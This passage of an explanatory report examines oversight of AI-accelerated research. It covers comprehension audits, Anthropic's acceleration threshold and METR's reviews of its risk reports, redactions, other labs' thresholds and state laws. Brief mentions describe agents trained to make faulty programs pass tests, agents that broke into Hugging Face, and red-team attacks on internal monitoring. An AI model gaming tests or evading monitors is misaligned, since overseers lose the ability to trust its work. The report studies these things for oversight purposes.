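If 10% of the company's contributions are failures, 22 audits have about a 90% chance of catching at least one, assuming the auditors recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only half, the chance falls to about 68%. Even if all 22 teams deserved to pass, as many as one in eight of the company's contributions could still be failures, at the usual 95% confidence level.

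No AI company had tried the audits when Bodkin and colleagues published their proposal in October 2026. They suggest a pilot in which two auditors grade each team separately and agree at least 90% of the time. But if the auditors found few gaps, it would be unclear whether staff understood their work or had been asked the wrong questions.

### The cost of understanding

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, or about 45 hours and seven hours per audit. The company's total excludes time spent training auditors and giving them access, as well as any delays after a failure. Qualified auditors may also be hard to find, because they need the same expertise as the researchers they question.

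The largest delay would probably come before the meeting, when staff try to understand what their agents have produced. Suppose a project takes 40 hours by hand, but a researcher with agents can finish it in eight. If understanding the result takes another 12 hours, the researcher is twice as fast instead of five times as fast. The researcher would recover some of those 12 hours later, because people who understand their code can fix it faster when it breaks.

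People may not need to understand everything the agents produce. Engineers have long relied on code that they haven't read, and automated tests and AI reviewers catch mistakes that people miss. Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review can't yet replace human understanding because nobody has proved AI review adequate, but the same is true of human understanding. It would be fairer to compare how many serious mistakes each method prevents for the same cost. A company that tried both audits and defect retrospectives could start by checking whether work that failed an audit later turned out to have more defects.

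Monitoring also depends on people understanding what it reveals. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board but let the test continue, a judgement that better monitoring alone would not have corrected.

### The comparison with compilers

Most programmers write in a language such as C, which a program called a compiler translates into the machine code that computers run. Most never read that machine code and have largely lost the ability to, which has done little harm. Chan and colleagues use the move to higher-level languages as an analogy for how automation could improve oversight, because these languages let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend.

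The comparison is encouraging, but compilers have advantages that agents lack. A programming language has precise rules for what each instruction means, so the source code largely determines what the program should do. A request to "remove the badly written pages" leaves hundreds of decisions to the agent. The agent might write a filter that also removes most poetry, and a reviewer couldn't tell that from reading the request.

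Compilers have also proved reliable over decades of use. They still have bugs, as Chan and colleagues note, but the bugs are rare. Agents make mistakes much more often, and developers replace the underlying models every few months. Training can also teach an agent to make a faulty program pass its tests because passing is rewarded, a risk that doesn't arise with compilers.

These differences matter less for some work. If an agent writes a tool for drawing charts, the user will probably notice when a chart looks wrong. An error in a training environment or a safety test can go unnoticed while it distorts every result that depends on it, so companies have more reason to insist on understanding that work.

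Agents would become more like compilers if people wrote exact specifications and software proved that the agents' code met them. People could then concentrate on understanding the specification, which might be much shorter than the code. This would work well for a sorting program, but researchers can't yet specify exactly which web pages will improve a model trained on them.

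## Do companies and governments act on what reviews find?

A review reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. Several developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability or acceleration at which they have said they will take specific safety measures, such as guarding a new generation of models more closely. Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration has an unusually full public record. In 2026 the company assessed itself against the threshold in two risk reports, METR reviewed both reports, and in November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

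### What the threshold measures

Anthropic (2026) lists the changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, when the company first published it. In March 2025 the company set separate thresholds for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research and models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. By February 2026 the company found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models could do entry-level research, and its assessments had become more subjective than it liked.

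On 24 February Anthropic replaced the policy with a new one. It would now publish regular risk reports on its models and a roadmap of safety goals, but its commitments would be less binding. An Anthropic employee wrote in the personal essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they expected some people to be upset about the move away from hard commitments. The employee added that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

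The new policy described the acceleration threshold as compressing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. Readers found this ambiguous because it could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or only doubling researchers' productivity. On 2 April Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress. It called this a minor edit, but by Greenblatt's formula, doubling productivity speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.5.

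*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the threshold worked by November. Anthropic meets the threshold if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also meets it if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

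Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would have expected without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The choice of baseline matters a lot. If a company normally gained 14 points a year on a capability index but had once sustained 18 without AI, doubling its pace would mean gaining 28 points a year by the first baseline and 36 by the second.

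Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to record all critical development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, an approach it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and internal tests that find more ways around its safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined. The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following those unilaterally. The April revision made clear that the company may choose to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it.

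### The February report

The February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, and argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace even the company's entry-level researchers. Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had mostly become too easy to be informative, so its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

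METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that this evidence didn't support the conclusion. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%, so even unanimous answers of "unlikely" couldn't have shown that the risk was very low.

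Five of the 16 participants initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but noted that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey.

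Contacting only these five could bias the result even without any pressure. If some employees misread the question and rated the model too high, while others misread it and rated the model too low, following up with only the high raters would correct only the first kind of mistake. The wording may also have influenced people, since the questions in the key table were about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

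METR's more basic objection was that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dangerous acceleration. If agents did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, progress could become much faster even if people still chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Reviewers of a model that only its developer uses would have no comparable public experience to draw on, so they would need much better evidence from the company.

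The review led to some small corrections. METR expected Anthropic to acknowledge the missing answer and to describe the tool improvements as "modest", so it published a second version without those two complaints. The main criticisms appear in both versions. METR also recommended tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research. By the autumn, Anthropic was sharing such data with METR's staff.

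METR began the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. Between those dates, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that neither the report nor the review covered.

### The August report

Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which METR also read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

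The public statement was true of the central estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it didn't show how close the company was to its threshold. With any realistic margin of error, an estimate of 1.97 can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2. METR thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative, and KSL quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

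METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The disagreement was therefore mainly about how much uncertainty Anthropic had disclosed.

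METR's review appeared on 5 November, more than two months after the report. For most of that time, people who had only the public version would have thought Anthropic was further from the threshold than Anthropic itself believed.

### Meeting the threshold on expected progress

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had to describe its risks to investors in a registration document known as an S-1. Zinner compares three versions:

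| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time before, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

The company based its determination on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

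Counting expected progress makes the threshold a better early warning. If Anthropic's pace suddenly doubled from its old trend of 13.6 index points a year, its models would take about five months to get as far above that trend as Mythos Preview was in April. Even that gap, in a single model, wasn't enough to show a lasting change. In those five months, the company would make as much progress as it used to make in ten. If it waited for conclusive benchmark scores before adding safeguards, the safeguards would come too late for several of its models.

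But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. In the filing, Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but couldn't share them because of the redactions.

It's unclear how much METR's work influenced the determination. On 5 November, five days before the announcement, METR published its assessment that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from her colleagues' assessment that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. But Anthropic had told investors on 2 November that it might soon cross it, and its staff had been discussing the same data with METR for weeks. The assessment may have changed Anthropic's mind, or both organisations may have reached similar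 conclusions from the same evidence.

At first, the announcement led to more promises of analysis than visible changes. Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that more reports would follow. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A week earlier, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, had said that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, along with new steps to strengthen safety and security.

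According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the plan is to have serious security and monitoring measures in place by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold. If so, it is most useful to check whether those measures already work. METR's *Updates* describe one such check. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, reported in October, also found several. Repeating the test at Anthropic after November would show whether its monitoring had improved, which a claim in a risk report cannot show.

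### What METR could see and publish

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic shows that a voluntary review can uncover a lot, though the public may see little of it. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR wide access to internal data, but the interviews with its employees excluded especially sensitive topics. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't test them independently.

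METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from it. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces McCandlish's explanation for the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for speeding up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

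The safety and commercial reasons for the redactions are both plausible. If Anthropic has found a way to double its pace, publishing the method could help every competitor do the same. But the commercial reason would apply even if publication posed no danger, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was risky and how much was only commercially valuable.

METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and most of its reasons for attributing about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Both are central to the disagreement between people who expect each generation of AI to speed up the next and people who expect compute and experiments to set the pace. As a result, only a few people have seen some of the best evidence on that question.

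A second evaluator or a government agency could read the full report under the same confidentiality rules and publish whether it agreed, without revealing the details to competitors. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the report and supports using a subpoena to get it.

Anthropic's control over METR's publications has varied a lot between projects.

| METR's work | What the company could withhold or stop | What METR could reveal about this |
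|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report | Sensitive details, or the whole review | That Anthropic had redacted something |
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Its own non-public information, or its participation | Redactions that METR thought were highly relevant |
| Autumn assessment | Any non-public information | That Anthropic had redacted something, and whether the findings depended on it |
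| Embedded access from October | Narrow categories of information | Whether METR agreed with the redactions |

A right to redact isn't always a problem. Anthropic made no redactions in the review of the February report, even though it could have vetoed the whole document. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered an earlier report, compared the redacted and unredacted drafts and judged the redactions justified on balance. The autumn assessment was different because the missing material included most of the best evidence.

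### How the relationship affects the reviewer

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about how METR's relations with companies influence its work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. None had the right to approve the final report, but any could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR offered this option partly because it needs good working relationships with them.

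The same concern affected smaller decisions. METR challenged redactions only if they were fairly important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its findings but wants clearer disclosure rules for future assessments.

Leaving out a weak and irrelevant criticism is good practice, but a reviewer who wants to be invited back may demand stronger evidence for bad news than for good news. Suppose a reviewer makes ten favourable and ten unfavourable observations, all equally well supported, and publishes nine of the favourable ones but only six of the unfavourable ones. The company would look better than it should, even if every published statement were accurate.

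The pressure comes mainly from access, because METR doesn't depend on AI companies for money. It relies on donations and can't accept them from employees of frontier AI companies. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of around $71 million. It does use a significant number of free tokens from the companies for evaluations and other research.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute redactions without revealing what they contain. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking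 significant control over what reviewers published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the August report's chapter on biological and chemical weapons, has narrower access and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares METR to the inspectors who work permanently inside large banks. Unlike a bank, which can't choose its inspectors or send them away, Anthropic selected METR and set up the arrangement voluntarily.

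Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which will elect most of the company's board after the share sale, has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to pick a lenient reviewer. However, the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

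### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. In a small informal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to that kind of help. The poll question was nearly the same as the test for "High", but such a poll is weak evidence.

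OpenAI's "Critical" level is met by either a superhuman AI researcher or a sustained fivefold acceleration, with a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Unlike Anthropic's threshold, this one comes with a commitment to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But the acceleration has to last several months, and three months at five times the 2024 pace would produce 15 months' worth of progress. A company that relied on this indicator alone would therefore stop very late.

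The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set one level for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. It set a higher level for AI that can automate the work of any team of AI researchers at Google at a similar cost. In September 2025, the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models at these levels.

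The three companies could therefore make identical progress and reach their thresholds at different times. A company that measures from the early 2020s would reach a doubling sooner than one that measures from its fastest year. Without a common baseline, readers can infer little from one company's announcement about whether its competitors are in the same position.

### Reviews that don't depend on an invitation

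Some proposals aim to make voluntary reviews more rigorous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI head of policy research Miles Brundage and colleagues, suggests four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify a company's claims continuously, using methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. Current practice is far from that level. METR warned in 2025 that its own review practices wouldn't be robust to a developer trying to game them.

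AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum requirements for an evaluator's independence, access and freedom to report how it did the work. Readers could use a standard like this to distinguish a serious evaluation from one in which the company controlled the result. Neither AEF-1 nor the assurance levels can make a company accept an audit.

A government could do that by licensing private verifiers. Gillian Hadfield, who helped to design the comprehension audits, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed a version of this. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and require companies to hire a licensed firm to check whether they were met. Verifiers could compete to find better methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of one that was too lenient. It would have to watch closely for leniency, because companies would have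 an incentive to hire whichever verifier was easiest to satisfy.

American states have started with less demanding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The framework has to cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models, and the developer has to send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

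New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

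| Approach | Does it reach models used only inside a company? | Can a finding stop work? |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance levels | Yes, if the company gives auditors access | No, they only indicate how much confidence an audit justifies |
| AEF-1 | Yes, if the company agrees to an evaluation | No |
| Licensed verifiers | Only if the law includes internal use | Only if the law makes a verifier's approval compulsory |
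| California's SB 53 | Yes, through the framework and reports to the state | No, but the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, where the developer's framework covers internal use | No, but the state can seek fines |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Potentially, since the audits are of developers and not of single releases | Not through an adverse audit alone |
| White House accord | Depends on the standards due in January | No, the commitments are voluntary |

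Internal use is especially important for AI research automation. Much of METR's evidence of acceleration came from three models that Anthropic had not released, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on an unreleased model. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered either case.

Fines for breaking a published framework could make voluntary commitments more reliable. If OpenAI reached its Critical level and continued development, for example, California might be able to fine it for breaking its promise to halt. But the risk of fines also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic's current policy contains fewer hard commitments than its earlier ones, so the company has fewer to break.

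The fines are also small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation, and so does the RAISE Act for a first violation. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every 12 minutes. Publicity, lawsuits or losing customers might worry a company more than the fine.

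### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models' capabilities. He expected progress to remain fast, but wanted more time to deal with risks such as loss of control, misuse and economic disruption. He also proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. That proposal led to METR's embedded access at Anthropic, and OpenAI has promised something similar.

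The two proposals support each other. A company could appear to slow down by releasing fewer models while continuing to improve the ones it uses internally. Evaluators with access to those internal models could detect this. But they would still need to agree on an index of progress, and companies would have a reason to game it. A company could comply by doing badly on the index's benchmarks while improving at something the index didn't cover.

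The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will host embedded evaluators on its own but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. He also thinks its core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, since Anthropic told investors that it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

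Anthropic has a reason not to act alone. If three companies are equally advanced and one halves its pace, the other two still advance the frontier as fast as before. The company that slowed down loses customers and perhaps its influence over safety standards. If all three halve their pace, everyone has more time and none falls behind.

But Anthropic's finances would make slowing down difficult even with an agreement. Observer reports that in November it had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. The $70.7 billion is more than twice its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Revenue grew about 12-fold over the year to the latest quarter, so the company may have no trouble paying. But it needs much of that growth to continue, and better models are its main way of attracting customers.

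METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, so Amodei's call hadn't yet produced a slowdown that METR could detect. This doesn't prove that the call was insincere, because he was asking for coordinated action.

### The case against mandatory review

Some opponents of mandatory review accept that AI is dangerous but think compulsory audits would do more harm than good. One practical problem is a shortage of qualified people. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said the organization had been struggling to hire enough researchers. If governments required audits before there were enough good auditors, companies might buy worthless certificates that made the public feel safer.

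A rough calculation suggests that the shortage of auditors is serious but manageable for a narrow audit. METR's autumn assessment took about 28 person-weeks. Repeating it twice a year at each of the six companies in the White House accord would take about 340 person-weeks a year, or around seven people working full time. That is more than a quarter of the roughly 25 technical staff METR lists, and the audits would cover only one kind of risk. Illinois's delay until 2028 gives auditors some time to train more people.

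Reviewers could also leak secrets, even unintentionally. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with access to several leading developers would be a very attractive target for spies. Companies could reduce this risk by keeping sensitive data on their own premises and hardware, as Anthropic does with METR's embedded staff.

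Mandatory review could also make people less candid. METR received much more information in the autumn than it had expected, partly because the arrangement was voluntary and Anthropic wanted the answer too. If an unfavourable finding could stop a company's research, its lawyers might limit what staff told the auditors. Bodkin and colleagues try to avoid part of this problem by protecting individuals who fail a comprehension audit, but the company would still have a lot to lose. Under a voluntary arrangement, though, reviewers see only what a company is willing to show them, and the least careful companies may not invite anyone.

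Rules that stop work automatically when a measure reaches a certain value face the strongest objection. METR and Anthropic had access to the same private report and still couldn't be sure whether the pace had doubled by July. Under a legal limit at a factor of 2, the right to continue would have depended on the choice of baseline and on whether 1.97 counted as 2. Companies would have a strong incentive to choose the methods that gave the lower answer. A strict limit in one country could also shift the work to developers elsewhere, which is one reason to want an international agreement.

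This objection is much weaker against a duty to disclose. A government could require companies to report their central estimates, margins of error and supporting evidence to a confidential reviewer, without requiring a pause at any particular number. Under such a rule, a company in Anthropic's position in August would have had to report that its estimate was close to 2, and the reviewer could have corrected the public impression within days. Someone would still have had to decide how to respond, but they would have known about the estimate before November.
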